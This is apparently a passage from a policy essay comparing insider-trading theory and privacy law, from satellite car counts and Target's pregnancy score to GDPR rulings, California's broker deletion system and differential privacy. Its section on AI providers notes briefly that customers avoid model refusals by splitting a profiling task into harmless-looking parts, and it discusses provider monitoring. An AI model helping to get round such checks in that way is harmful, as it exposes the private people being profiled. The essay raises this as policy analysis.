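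Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2021), in *Informed Trading and Its Regulation*, argue that trading on clever analysis of public news makes prices more accurate but shares more expensive to trade, just as trading on leaked secrets does. Whether the gain in accuracy outweighs the higher trading costs therefore has to be measured. In the parking-lot studies, trading costs rose about three years before prices became more accurate.

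Kronman's argument fits the pregnancy case badly. He asks when the better-informed party must speak, but the customer already knows she is pregnant. She doesn't know that the shop knows. Posner, in *An Economic Theory of Privacy*, also from 1978, applies the same economics to personal facts. He would let a shrewd bargainer keep quiet about the results of research, but would make a homeowner reveal hidden defects, because the owner learned of them at almost no cost. People learn most facts about themselves the same way, so Posner sees little reason to protect those either. In his view, a worker who hides a serious illness from an employer resembles a seller who hides a defect. This reasoning favors investigators over the people they investigate.

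Posner's own exceptions help the customer, though. He accepts that people may keep something private, such as nudity, if their secrecy misleads nobody. A shopper who buys lotion without mentioning a pregnancy misleads nobody either, since the lotion costs the shop the same either way. He also thought magazines should be free to sell their subscriber lists, because the facts in them were trivial and could do subscribers little harm. That was a reasonable description of a mailing list in 1978, but not of purchase records from which a program can infer a medical condition, so the right answer under his test changes as software improves.

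### Could the other side catch up?

In 1979 the legal scholar Victor Brudney proposed a different standard, under which an advantage is unfair if others cannot lawfully overcome it, "no matter how great may be their diligence or large their resources" (quoted in Ayres and Choi). He thought such advantages harm the market through adverse selection. He did not demand equal knowledge, since he accepted that investors differ in wealth, diligence and intelligence, and thought a duty to share everything would destroy the incentive to do research.

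By this standard, a data subscription costing hundreds of thousands of dollars a year is no barrier, because anyone with enough money can buy it. But most investors would lose money by doing so. If car counts cost $300,000 a year and added three percentage points to the return on the shares they covered, only someone with more than $10 million in those shares would profit from buying the data. Brudney's defenders could answer that small investors can pool their savings in a fund that can afford the subscription, but this does little for people who pick their own shares.

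An unreleased AI model is a harder case, because investors cannot subscribe to it. Rivals could perhaps build an equivalent, but it is unclear whether Brudney's "resources" include billions of dollars and several years. He also narrowed his definition to cover mainly advantages acquired for purposes other than trading, since taking those away does not reduce research. An AI company that traded on its unreleased model would fit this description well, because it would have built the model anyway to sell access to it. A hedge fund that trained a private model for trading would not. An investor on the other side of the trade would be at the same disadvantage in both cases, so the standard depends heavily on why the advantage exists.

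Some advantages are open to everybody but useful mainly to whoever gets them first. Yadav (2019), in *Insider Trading and Market Structure*, uses the term "structural insiders" for traders whose computers are close enough to an exchange to act on news before others see it. Anyone with enough money can try to join them, but the second-fastest connection is worth much less. Bullard describes news wires that sold subscribers early access to announcements that could move share prices, a practice the Securities and Exchange Commission tolerated. Car counts give a less extreme advantage because several funds can use them at once.

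Ayres and Choi think Brudney's line is unworkable in practice. Barnett (1992), in *Rational Bargaining Theory and Contract*, objects more fundamentally to any general duty to share knowledge. He argues that a legal excuse for escaping a contract has to describe something exceptional, because an excuse that applied to every contract would abolish contracts. Every seller runs the risk that the buyer knows more or would have paid more. If each trader could demand a truthful answer to the question Laidlaw asked Organ, no commodity markets would be left. An advocate of equal access therefore has to explain which kinds of ignorance are exceptional.

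Barnett distinguishes facts about the thing sold from facts about the demand for it. A seller who knows that his eggs are inferior must tell a buyer who assumes they are Grade A, but a buyer who has read a new study showing that eggs are healthier than people thought may keep it to herself. Shares are hard to classify this way. A retailer's sales are part of what its shares are worth, so a short seller who knows that sales have fallen resembles the egg seller. But the short seller has no inside access to the retailer, and he learned of the fall from data that the buyer could have bought.

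Douglas (2023) traces these disputes to two incompatible ideas of fairness in insider trading law. The first is that the owner of information has the exclusive right to use it, and the second is that everyone should have equal access to it. The car counts are fair under the first idea and unfair under the second. In another essay, Douglas grants that people with well-placed friends are privileged in the stock market, but asks what makes that privilege unfair when society accepts so many others.

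The pregnant customer cannot catch up at any price, because the shop doesn't sell her its score or the model behind it. By Brudney's measure, her disadvantage is worse than the small investor's. But she mainly lacks knowledge of how the shop sees her, and giving her the model is unlikely to help much. She would probably prefer that the shop did not have the score.

### Gains that only move wealth

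Kronman assumes that society wants more of the information people search for. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, shows that it sometimes doesn't. He separates discovery, which reveals something that would otherwise stay hidden, from foreknowledge, which means learning early what everyone will learn in time. Finding the properties of a new alloy is discovery, and learning next year's weather in advance is foreknowledge.

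In his example, everybody owns 100 bushels of corn now and a claim to either 200 bushels next year if the weather is good or 80 if it is bad. People can trade these claims in advance. A claim to one bushel costs 0.3 bushels of today's corn if it pays out in good weather, and 0.5 if it pays out in bad weather. Suppose one woman secretly learns that the weather will be good. She sells her claim to the 80 bad-weather bushels, which she knows is worthless, for the equivalent of 40 bushels today, and uses that to buy 133 more good-weather bushels. At harvest she has 333 bushels instead of 200, and her neighbors have 133 fewer between them. The forecast has no value to the community as a whole, because nobody has grown any more corn. If everyone had heard it, prices would have changed at once and each person would have kept 200 bushels.

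People will still spend real resources to know what others don't. Suppose car counts allow funds to win $10 million a year from other investors. Competing funds would together pay up to $10 million for images, software and analysts, even if more accurate prices were worth only $1 million to everyone else. Differences of opinion make the waste worse. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and yields $5 worth of knowledge about which horses to breed. An owner who expects to win $90 in bets would not stage it alone, but several owners who are each sure of their own horse will share the cost. Funds are in a similar position when each believes it has the best AI analyst.

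The most deliberate research may also be the most wasteful, which undercuts Kronman's argument. *Mistake in Contract* considers both how information was acquired and whether it is productive. It argues that the law should protect productive information that someone deliberately sought, but finds no economic need to protect what people learn by chance. Research that merely moves wealth falls outside that protection, however hard the researcher worked.

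A forecast can benefit the whole community when people can use it to decide what to grow. In a second version of the example, each person can give up one bushel today to grow either 25 more bushels in good weather or 24 more in bad weather. At the original prices, the bad-weather crop is worth 12 bushels and the good-weather crop 7.5, so everyone plants for bad weather. Even the woman who knows the weather will be good does this, because she can sell the useless crop in advance to people who don't know. If the news becomes public, everyone switches to the good-weather crop and the community has more to eat. Hirshleifer notes that she has a reason to publish the news once she has finished buying, since that raises the value of what she bought.

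Barnett objects that trading on a secret already spreads it, because the trader's orders move the price, and that prices combine knowledge nobody could collect otherwise. He thinks the size of the head start doesn't matter in principle, but concedes that a right to stay silent would do much less for society if the news always reached everyone within hours, as it did in New Orleans. Car counts give investors a head start of weeks, but prices were slow to reflect them at first, so suppliers and lenders got no warning that they might have acted on. The dividend study is better evidence of a productive use, since large investors in it seem to have used satellite data to stop managers from wasting money. Hirshleifer reaches no verdict on research in general, because the size of the private gain has no fixed relation to the benefit for everyone else.

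A pregnancy score also mostly moves wealth. Guessing early that customers will need diapers doesn't make them buy more, so the main effect is to take sales from other shops. If the shop raises its prices for anxious first-time parents, it also takes money from them. The score creates new value only if it helps the shop tell customers about a product they wanted and would not have found.

### When the facts are about a person

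These theories don't explain why Target's customers were upset, since many of them had received nothing worse than a discount, but Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity does. It holds that people judge a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which the information arose. Those norms depend on the kind of information, whom it concerns, who receives it and on what terms. A patient who tells her doctor about a pregnancy expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary, but not a shop. A customer who buys a bottle of lotion expects the shop to use the record for restocking or a refund. Target instead used such records to calculate a score that gave its marketing department medical information about the customer. It hid the baby coupons among ads for lawn mowers, which shows that it expected many customers to object.

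There is some evidence that people care who receives their information. When Monteiro and colleagues showed ChatGPT users what a model could infer about them, even those who worried a lot about privacy were generally comfortable with the provider making such inferences. They were markedly less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using those inferences. This small study provides little evidence about people who avoid chatbots.

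The car counts break no obvious norm, because they identify nobody and anyone can look at a parking lot. Companies do have some legal protection against being watched. In 1970 a US appeals court held that photographing a half-built DuPont chemical plant from an airplane was an improper way to learn a trade secret, even though the photographers had stayed in public airspace. But DuPont's unfinished plant exposed a secret process, while a retailer's lot shows only what any shopper can see. The vendor would break a norm if it instead estimated sales from the phone locations of individual shoppers, who had shared them to get a weather forecast. Nissenbaum would treat the two methods differently, but Brudney and Hirshleifer would not, because the fund would make the same trade at the expense of the same investors.

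The weak point of this theory is that norms change, and companies help to change them. Many people with loyalty cards now assume that shops track them, so a practice that was shocking in 2012 may become normal because companies kept doing it. Nissenbaum's answer is that existing norms are only a starting point, and that a new practice can replace them if it serves the values of the setting better. That is reasonable, but it requires some agreement about the purpose of a setting, and people agree more about what hospitals are for than about what shops owe their customers. Inferences add another difficulty, since nobody told the shop about the pregnancy. For Engelmann and Nissenbaum, however, the shop's purpose matters too, so it could not excuse itself by saying it had only collected receipts.

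The legal scholar Daniel Solove goes further and treats aggregation as a harm in itself. In a 2006 classification of privacy problems, he argued that people reveal each fact with some idea of what it will show, and that combining the facts defeats those expectations. On this view, the customer loses something when the shop calculates her score, even if it never sends a coupon. Cofone, in *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, defends a similar position against people who say they have nothing to hide. He thinks it is contradictory to value privacy but count its loss as a harm only when it leads to theft or other tangible damage. He adds that people cannot meaningfully consent to conclusions they could not have predicted when they clicked "I agree".

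Posner would reply that people reveal facts selectively to manage what others think of them, and that others are entitled to check. This is more convincing for a business partner than for a shop. A more damaging objection is that a good doctor also combines facts from a medical history, and most people are glad of it. If aggregation is always a harm, the theory needs a way to tell when the harm is trivial, and Solove's classification doesn't supply one. The score may also be wrong, and conceptual overfitting makes this more likely for traits vaguer than pregnancy. A wrong score reveals no secret, but the shop will still treat the customer as if the score were right.

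The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier frame the complaint as collective rather than individual. They describe *prediction power*, the ability of an organization with data on many people to predict private facts about almost anybody. Target's baby registry created a data externality of this kind, because data from women who willingly signed up let the company recognize pregnancy in others. On their account, the imbalance lies between the company and everyone it can score, so it would exist even if the company never used the model against a particular woman.

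The best answer is that the harm comes from the power to act on a prediction, as in the tattoo company's case. A shop has little such power over a customer who can go elsewhere, and an investor who distrusts better-informed traders can buy an index fund and seldom trade. An employer with the same pregnancy score could do far more damage, but in 1978 Congress barred most employers from discriminating against pregnant women, whatever the employers knew. A rule against acting on a prediction still allows companies to make useful predictions. But it works only if someone can tell when a company has broken it, and a rejected applicant rarely sees the score. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore have the stronger argument wherever the use of the prediction is hidden.

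### Three points of disagreement

The theories reach different verdicts because they attach weight to different facts about the two cases.

| | Car counts | Pregnancy score |
|---|---|---|
| Could the losing side catch up? | Yes, with enough money | No, because the shop keeps the score to itself |
| Is the person described also the one who loses? | No. The counts describe shoppers, and other investors lose | Yes, if the shop charges her more or tells others |
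| Is the knowledge useful beyond the transfer? | Somewhat, once prices adjust or investors restrain managers | Only if the offers help her |

Brudney's theory depends on the first row, Nissenbaum's and Solove's mainly on the second, and Hirshleifer's on the third. Kronman's argument is strongest when the answer in the third row is yes, because there is little point in encouraging research that only moves money around. On these grounds, the car counts look more wasteful than unfair. Nobody in the parking lot lost anything, and the investors who lost money could have hired someone to buy the data. The pregnancy score is harder to defend, particularly because the shop disguised what it knew.

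Publishing the information would have opposite effects in the two cases. If the vendor released its car counts to everyone at once, the fund would lose its head start and suppliers and lenders would get their warning, although somebody else would have to pay for the satellites. If the shop published its pregnancy scores, the customer's employer and neighbors would learn of a pregnancy she had told nobody about.

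## Which rules could limit harmful aggregation?

Lawmakers can intervene at several stages, from the recording of data to the profit someone makes from it. They can protect the data, control the form in which a company releases it, restrict the analysis, put duties on the companies that supply AI models, or change the market in which someone profits. Insider-trading law and bans on personalized pricing apply late, when someone uses a conclusion drawn from the data. Early rules don't depend on anyone noticing misuse, but they also block many harmless uses.

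### Facts that data reveal indirectly

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives extra protection to data on health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. A company may process such data only under an exception, such as the person's explicit consent.

In 2022, in case C-184/20, the EU Court of Justice considered whether that protection covers facts that others can only infer. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but it usually shows whether someone is in a same-sex relationship. The Court held that data get the extra protection if others can learn a sensitive fact from them by "comparison or deduction".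 It also described the mosaic effect, in which these details could do more harm together because they add up to a detailed picture of a private life. The commission said it lacked the staff to check the declarations itself, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to publish them.

*Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2024) extends the idea to shopping. A German pharmacist sold medicines on Amazon without asking customers for explicit consent, and a competitor sued. The Court ruled that an online order for a medicine that only pharmacies may sell is health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer may be buying it for someone else. It also ruled that countries may allow competitors to bring such cases, which matters because customers may never find out what has been inferred about them.

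The Court accepted that a conclusion about someone's health may be only probable, but set no minimum probability. Suppose a bottle of unscented lotion raises the chance that a customer is pregnant from 1% to 1.5%. If that makes the receipt health data, almost every receipt is health data, and a supermarket needs explicit consent to keep its records. If it doesn't, a shop like Target could record purchases of all 25 revealing products without that consent, and the extra protection would begin only when it combined them. The narrower reading seems more workable, but a shop could then sell the raw receipts to another company that combines them.

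According to Mondaq's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data*, the UK regulator asks whether a company intends to draw a sensitive inference or to treat someone differently because of it, while the EU Court considers intention irrelevant. The UK test would cover Target, which built its score on purpose, but would probably miss a shop that sold receipts without asking what the buyer wanted them for.

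### When nameless data count as personal

The GDPR does not apply to data that nobody can link to a person, so companies have a reason to argue that their records are anonymous. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerns a common arrangement in which one organization knows the names and another receives only coded records. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the EU agency that handles failing banks asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte in coded form, and several people complained that the agency had not told them.

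The Court held that coded records are not always personal data for everyone who holds them, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people in them. But the agency could identify those people, so it had to tell them about the transfer, whether or not Deloitte could identify them too. The case arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way the GDPR does.

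On this approach, whether a file counts as personal data can depend on what its holder is able to do, and AI has changed what holders can do. The comments were free text, and Lermen and colleagues' system identified people from their writing for a few dollars each. A file that was anonymous to its recipient in 2017 could since have become personal data without anyone editing it.

The European Commission wanted to write a test of this kind into the GDPR itself, so that data would not count as personal for one company just because another could identify the person. It included the change in the Digital Omnibus, a package proposed on November 19, 2025 (Inside Privacy, *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*). Member state governments removed the change from their drafts the following February. Their final position, agreed on October 21, 2026, keeps the existing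 definition and adds standards for coding data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the position would also let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", although people could object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, so the current definition still applies.

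Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". The criticism has some merit if a receipt for lotion counts as health data. But a test that considers each data holder separately is poorly suited to aggregation. Two companies might each be unable to identify anybody, yet both could sell their files to a third company that might identify people by combining them.

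### California's deletion system

California also counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that consumers may ask to see such inferences, including those drawn from public records. A customer could therefore ask a shop for her pregnancy score, but she would have to suspect that it exists, and the shop could keep its formula secret. She might not be able to have the score deleted, because the state's general right to deletion covers only data that a business collected from the consumer.

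Data brokers face a stricter rule. *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, describes a website that has let Californians send one deletion request to more than 600 brokers since January 1, 2026. The site converts a person's details into codes, and each broker converts its own records the same way and looks for matches. Since August 1, brokers have had to process requests in 45-day cycles, delete matching data, and delete it again if they collect it later. If the details match several people, the broker may keep the data but not sell it.

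If a broker knows a customer only by an old email address or her phone's advertising number, it will not find her records unless she included that identifier in her deletion request. The records hardest to link to a name are therefore the most likely to remain, and an AI system may still be able to link them to her through other clues.

More than 600,000 Californians had used the system by November 24, 2026, with an average of over 200 deletions each, according to agency figures quoted by Tobin (2026) in *The Fine Print*. He notes that the agency's earlier count was of profiles that brokers had "reported deleted". Brokers' reports are not always accurate. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) says that some have filed incorrect registrations. Brokers must state in these filings, for example, whether they sold data to law enforcement, foreign actors or developers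 of generative AI. The fine is $200 for each day an error stays in the register. One Virginia company paid $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. Ignoring deletion requests could cost far more, at $200 per request per day, or $120 million a day for 600,000 requests.

The system would best protect someone like the church official whose phone location data a news site bought. It does little about data externalities, because only about 2% of the state's adults use it and brokers can still learn patterns from everyone else. It also doesn't cover companies that collect data directly from their own customers. Brokers may keep information that the government makes public, according to JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. The voter list that Sweeney bought was this kind of public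 record.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on data brokers, but it restricts some of their foreign sales. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has limited transfers of bulk sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries, and to companies they control. The yearly limit is, for example, location data on 1,000 devices or health data on 10,000 people, even if the seller removes names. The rule adds up only the dealings between the same seller and buyer, so a buyer could stay under the limit by getting data on 900 phones from each of ten brokers, unless regulators treated this as deliberate evasion, which the rule forbids. The rule would not have covered the soldiers' workouts on Strava, which were already public, and it does not affect domestic buyers.

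### Why removing names is a weak safe harbor

Other American rules are more lenient. Many contain a *safe harbor*, which protects a company from liability if it takes certain steps, such as removing names. Wang argues that these provisions fail because they apply to each company's data separately, while a buyer can combine data from several companies.

Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, and two brokers sell records on them that carry a phone's advertising number instead of a name. One broker's file shows that a phone's owner drives a red car and has two children, which is true of 100 adults in the town. The other's shows that the same owner works nights and keeps a dog, which is also true of 100 adults. If the two groups are unrelated, only about one person is in both. Each broker can truthfully say that its file singles out nobody, yet someone who buys both files and knows the town can name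 the phone's owner.

Wang calls the resulting injuries "network harms" and proposes that courts consider them when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sues a broker for unfair practices. The proposal would reach companies that make re-identification easier without being grossly careless. Wang uses the example of the FTC's case against a company called Kochava, with which the agency had begun to test its powers against brokers in federal court.

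The argument is difficult to apply because a broker can't know everything its rivals sell or its customers already own. Like the government's mosaic claims about secret records, it also has no natural limit. Courts could narrow it by asking what a broker should reasonably have known about data on open sale, and California's public register now provides some of that information.

### Statistics that hide each person

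Differential privacy, the technique in Kasy's example of the job seekers, avoids guessing what else a buyer knows. It works by adding randomness to results. A system has the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any person and any possible result,

probability of the result with her data ≤ e^ε × probability of the result with different data from her

where e is about 2.718. At ε = 0, the result cannot depend on anybody's data, and a larger ε lets more information through.

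Suppose the employer asks each of those job seekers whether she plans to have children, and she secretly flips a coin before answering. On heads, she answers truthfully. On tails, she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who plans to have children will say yes 75% of the time, and someone who doesn't will say yes 25% of the time. The first probability is three times the second, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If 40% of applicants plan to have children, a yes raises the employer's estimate for that applicant from 40% to 67%.

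The employer can still learn the group pattern. Suppose 60% of 5,000 applicants aged about 30 plan to have children, compared with 10% of 5,000 applicants aged about 50. About 55% of the younger group and 30% of the older group will say yes. The employer can subtract the 25 percentage points that come from random answers and double the rest, which gives the true shares to within a point or two. It can then treat every applicant aged about 30 as likely to have children, including those who never answered.

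A stricter privacy setting would not prevent this. At ε = 0.1, a yes answer would raise the estimate for one applicant only from 40% to about 42%. With ten thousand answers, the estimate of the overall share would have a typical error of ten percentage points, but with a million the error would fall to one point. A large platform can therefore give each user strong privacy protection and still learn how to predict everyone else.

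Differential privacy is the only technique here that limits what an attacker can learn by aggregating results. The privacy parameters (ε) of separate releases add up, so ten releases at ε = 0.1 can together change the odds of any claim about a person's data by a factor of at most 2.7, whatever else the attacker knows. This works only if one organization tracks the total, and two companies with data on the same person usually don't keep a shared one. Few laws require the technique. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, with a total ε of 19.61 for the figures that states use to draw electoral districts. In the worst case that allows a factor of over 300 million, which is a weak formal guarantee, though the real protection is probably much better.

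Lermen and colleagues say that older methods, including differential privacy, do not account for attacks like theirs because they were designed for structured databases. This criticism applies better to *k-anonymity*, which makes each record match several others on a chosen list of columns, than to differential privacy, whose guarantee does not depend on the attacker's method. In practice, though, differential privacy is hard to apply to written posts, because adding enough randomness to hide the writer would usually make a post useless.

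### Limits on what an analyst may conclude

The GDPR also requires a company to collect personal data for a stated purpose and bars it from later using them for an incompatible one, even if it holds them lawfully. Chen and colleagues think automated profiling violates this principle, because people publish something for a limited purpose and a stranger combines it with other facts for a different one. They reviewed the policies of ten large social media platforms and apps that had added AI features, and half explicitly stated that the AI uses what people post. In some incidents, AI search tools still displayed phone numbers and other personal details after the original posts had been deleted. The researchers reported the problems to the platforms, and only one indicated that it intended to act.

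The EU's Digital Markets Act deals with aggregation more directly. Since March 2024, it has barred the largest online platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because users of Facebook and Instagram had to either accept the combination or pay for a subscription. The rule still relies on individual consent, which platforms may obtain for little in return when other people's data already reveal most of what they want to know. It also doesn't cover a stranger who uses AI to analyze someone's data, and the GDPR exempts purely personal activities.

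In 2019 Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study law and data ethics at Oxford, proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". It would apply to inferences that are intrusive or damaging to someone's reputation, hard to verify, and used in important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the conclusion is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

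The reliability requirement would rule out many of the cases that Engelmann and Nissenbaum criticize, such as depression scores based on the colors in photographs. A pregnancy score would probably meet it, so the decision would depend on whether lotion purchases are an acceptable basis for inferring pregnancy, which people disagree about. No country has adopted the proposal in full, and nobody has tested how companies would respond.

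Some European laws come close to limiting harmful aggregation. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR restricts, if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 it ruled that a woman in Austria was entitled to an explanation of how her data had led to an automated credit check that cost her a €10-a-month phone contract. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned some inferences. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by political opinion or sexual orientation. These bans do not cover the same inferences drawn from posts or purchases.

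Another approach is to judge requests together. Suppose a company lets its staff look up average salaries but not individual ones. Someone asks for the average of a ten-person team, which is $50,000, and then for the average of everyone in the team except Ann, which is $48,000. Each answer looks harmless, but the ten salaries total $500,000 and the other nine total $432,000, so Ann earns $68,000. A system that remembers the first request can refuse the second. Statistical agencies apply a similar idea when they let researchers work with detailed records only on the agencies' computers and check the results before releasing them. Judging requests together fails if two people share their answers or if one of the figures is in another organization's database. It also requires a log of who asked for what, which is more behavioral data.

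### What AI providers can stop

AI providers can set rules for everyone who uses their models. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to aggregate or profile other people's private or sensitive information without authorization. This rule is a contract term, and it is unclear whether it covers profiles built entirely from public facts. Models can also refuse such requests, but they rarely did in Chen and colleagues' test, and a customer can avoid refusals by splitting the job into parts that look harmless.

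Monitoring a customer's requests over time would address that weakness. A provider might notice an account that summarizes thousands of strangers' posts and then compares the summaries with professional profiles. But recruiters, journalists and fraud investigators do similar things, so the provider would have to judge the customer's purpose. A customer can also divide the steps among several providers, or run an openly available model on a private computer, where no provider monitors the requests. Lermen and colleagues, who suggest such monitoring, also withheld their code and exact prompts, which makes their method harder to copy, though probably not for long.

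Websites may be in a better position to limit aggregation, because an attacker needs their users' posts. Lermen and colleagues estimate, by a rough extrapolation, that their method would find about 35% of people even among a million candidates, at 90% precision. Limits on bulk copying could keep an attacker from assembling that many candidates. They would not protect a person whose posts the attacker already has, since a few pages are enough to start a search of the open web.

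### Short positions, shared data and stronger models

In financial markets, a rule can require investors to disclose their positions without restricting the analysis behind them. The SEC adopted Rule 13f-2 in 2023 to make investment managers report large short positions monthly, generally those worth at least $10 million or 2.5% of a company's shares. The SEC would then publish the total for each company, without naming the managers, about a month after the reporting month ends. In August 2025 a federal appeals court told the SEC to reconsider the rule's economic effects together with those of a related rule, but left the rule in place. In December 2025 the SEC postponed compliance until January 2028.

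Even if the rule had been in force, it would hardly have helped the individuals who bought shares in retailers with emptying parking lots. A fund with $1 million in each short position would usually have had nothing to report, and the totals, published a month late, would often have appeared after the earnings announcement. The EU requires faster and more detailed disclosure. Anyone with a net short position of at least 0.5% of a company's shares must publish it under their own name by the next trading day. Stephan Jank and colleagues found in 2021 that many short sellers in Germany kept their positions just below that threshold to avoid disclosure. Stricter rules would help others copy informed investors, but would also reduce the reward for finding bad news.

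Giving more investors the data could shrink the advantage directly, but a partial measure may hurt the people it leaves out. In the dealer market described earlier, raising the share of informed traders from 20% to 80% leaves the uninformed traders' total losses unchanged but spreads them over a quarter as many people, so each loses four times as much. Publishing the data to everyone at the same moment, as governments do with official statistics, avoids this if investors or their funds can use the figures, though someone else then has to pay for the satellites.

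Sharing data about identifiable people carries a different risk, because each additional company that receives the data might misuse or lose it. In September 2025 a US judge ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search data, to weaken a monopoly that the court had found illegal. Such an order can help rivals catch up, but search records can reveal a great deal about the people who made the searches. In 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified one of them, a widow in Georgia.

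Wider access to strong models has similarly mixed effects. If every fund can run the same AI analyst, competition should remove much of the profit from analyzing public records, and a shopper with a better agent might bargain on more equal terms. Strong models can also show people what a stranger could learn about them and help them rewrite their posts. But wider access lets more people identify an anonymous blogger, and being able to identify her stalker's accounts doesn't help her. Sharing a model among investors tends to reduce their advantages over one another because they are in roughly the same position, while sharing a tool for exposing people mainly increases the number who can do it. A provider can ease this conflict between benefits and harms by offering a strong model only through its own service, where it can monitor use. If it releases the model openly, it permanently loses that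 control.

The table lists the options in the order in which they act.

| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra protection for inferred sensitive facts | Yes, in the EU | Clear court rulings, but little on compliance | Inferences about income or habits |
| Right to see inferences | Yes, in California | Little | People who don't know to ask |
| Deletion by data brokers | Yes, in California | Over 200 reported deletions per user | Companies' own customers, public records and patterns learned from others |
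| Limits on bulk sales abroad | Yes, in the US | Little public evidence | Domestic buyers and public posts |
| Safe harbor for nameless data | Yes, in many laws | Researchers have often re-identified people | Buyers who combine files |
| Differential privacy | Mostly voluntary | Mathematical proof | Group patterns and ordinary text |
| Limits on purpose and on combining data | Yes, in the EU | One large fine; half of ten platforms let AI use posts | Strangers, and users who consent |
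| Right to reasonable inferences | Only in part, in the EU | Untested as a whole | Accurate inferences that still do harm |
| Judging requests together | In some statistical agencies | Works within one database | People who share answers, and outside data |
| AI providers' refusals and monitoring | Company policy | Models rarely refused in one study | Divided tasks and openly available models |
| Publishing short positions | Yes in the EU; postponed to 2028 in the US | Some traders stay just below the EU threshold | Small positions and late figures |
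| Wider access to data | In a few cases | Mostly theory | Those still left out, and the people described |
| Wider access to strong models | No general rule | Early gains for hedge funds have faded | People whom the models can expose |
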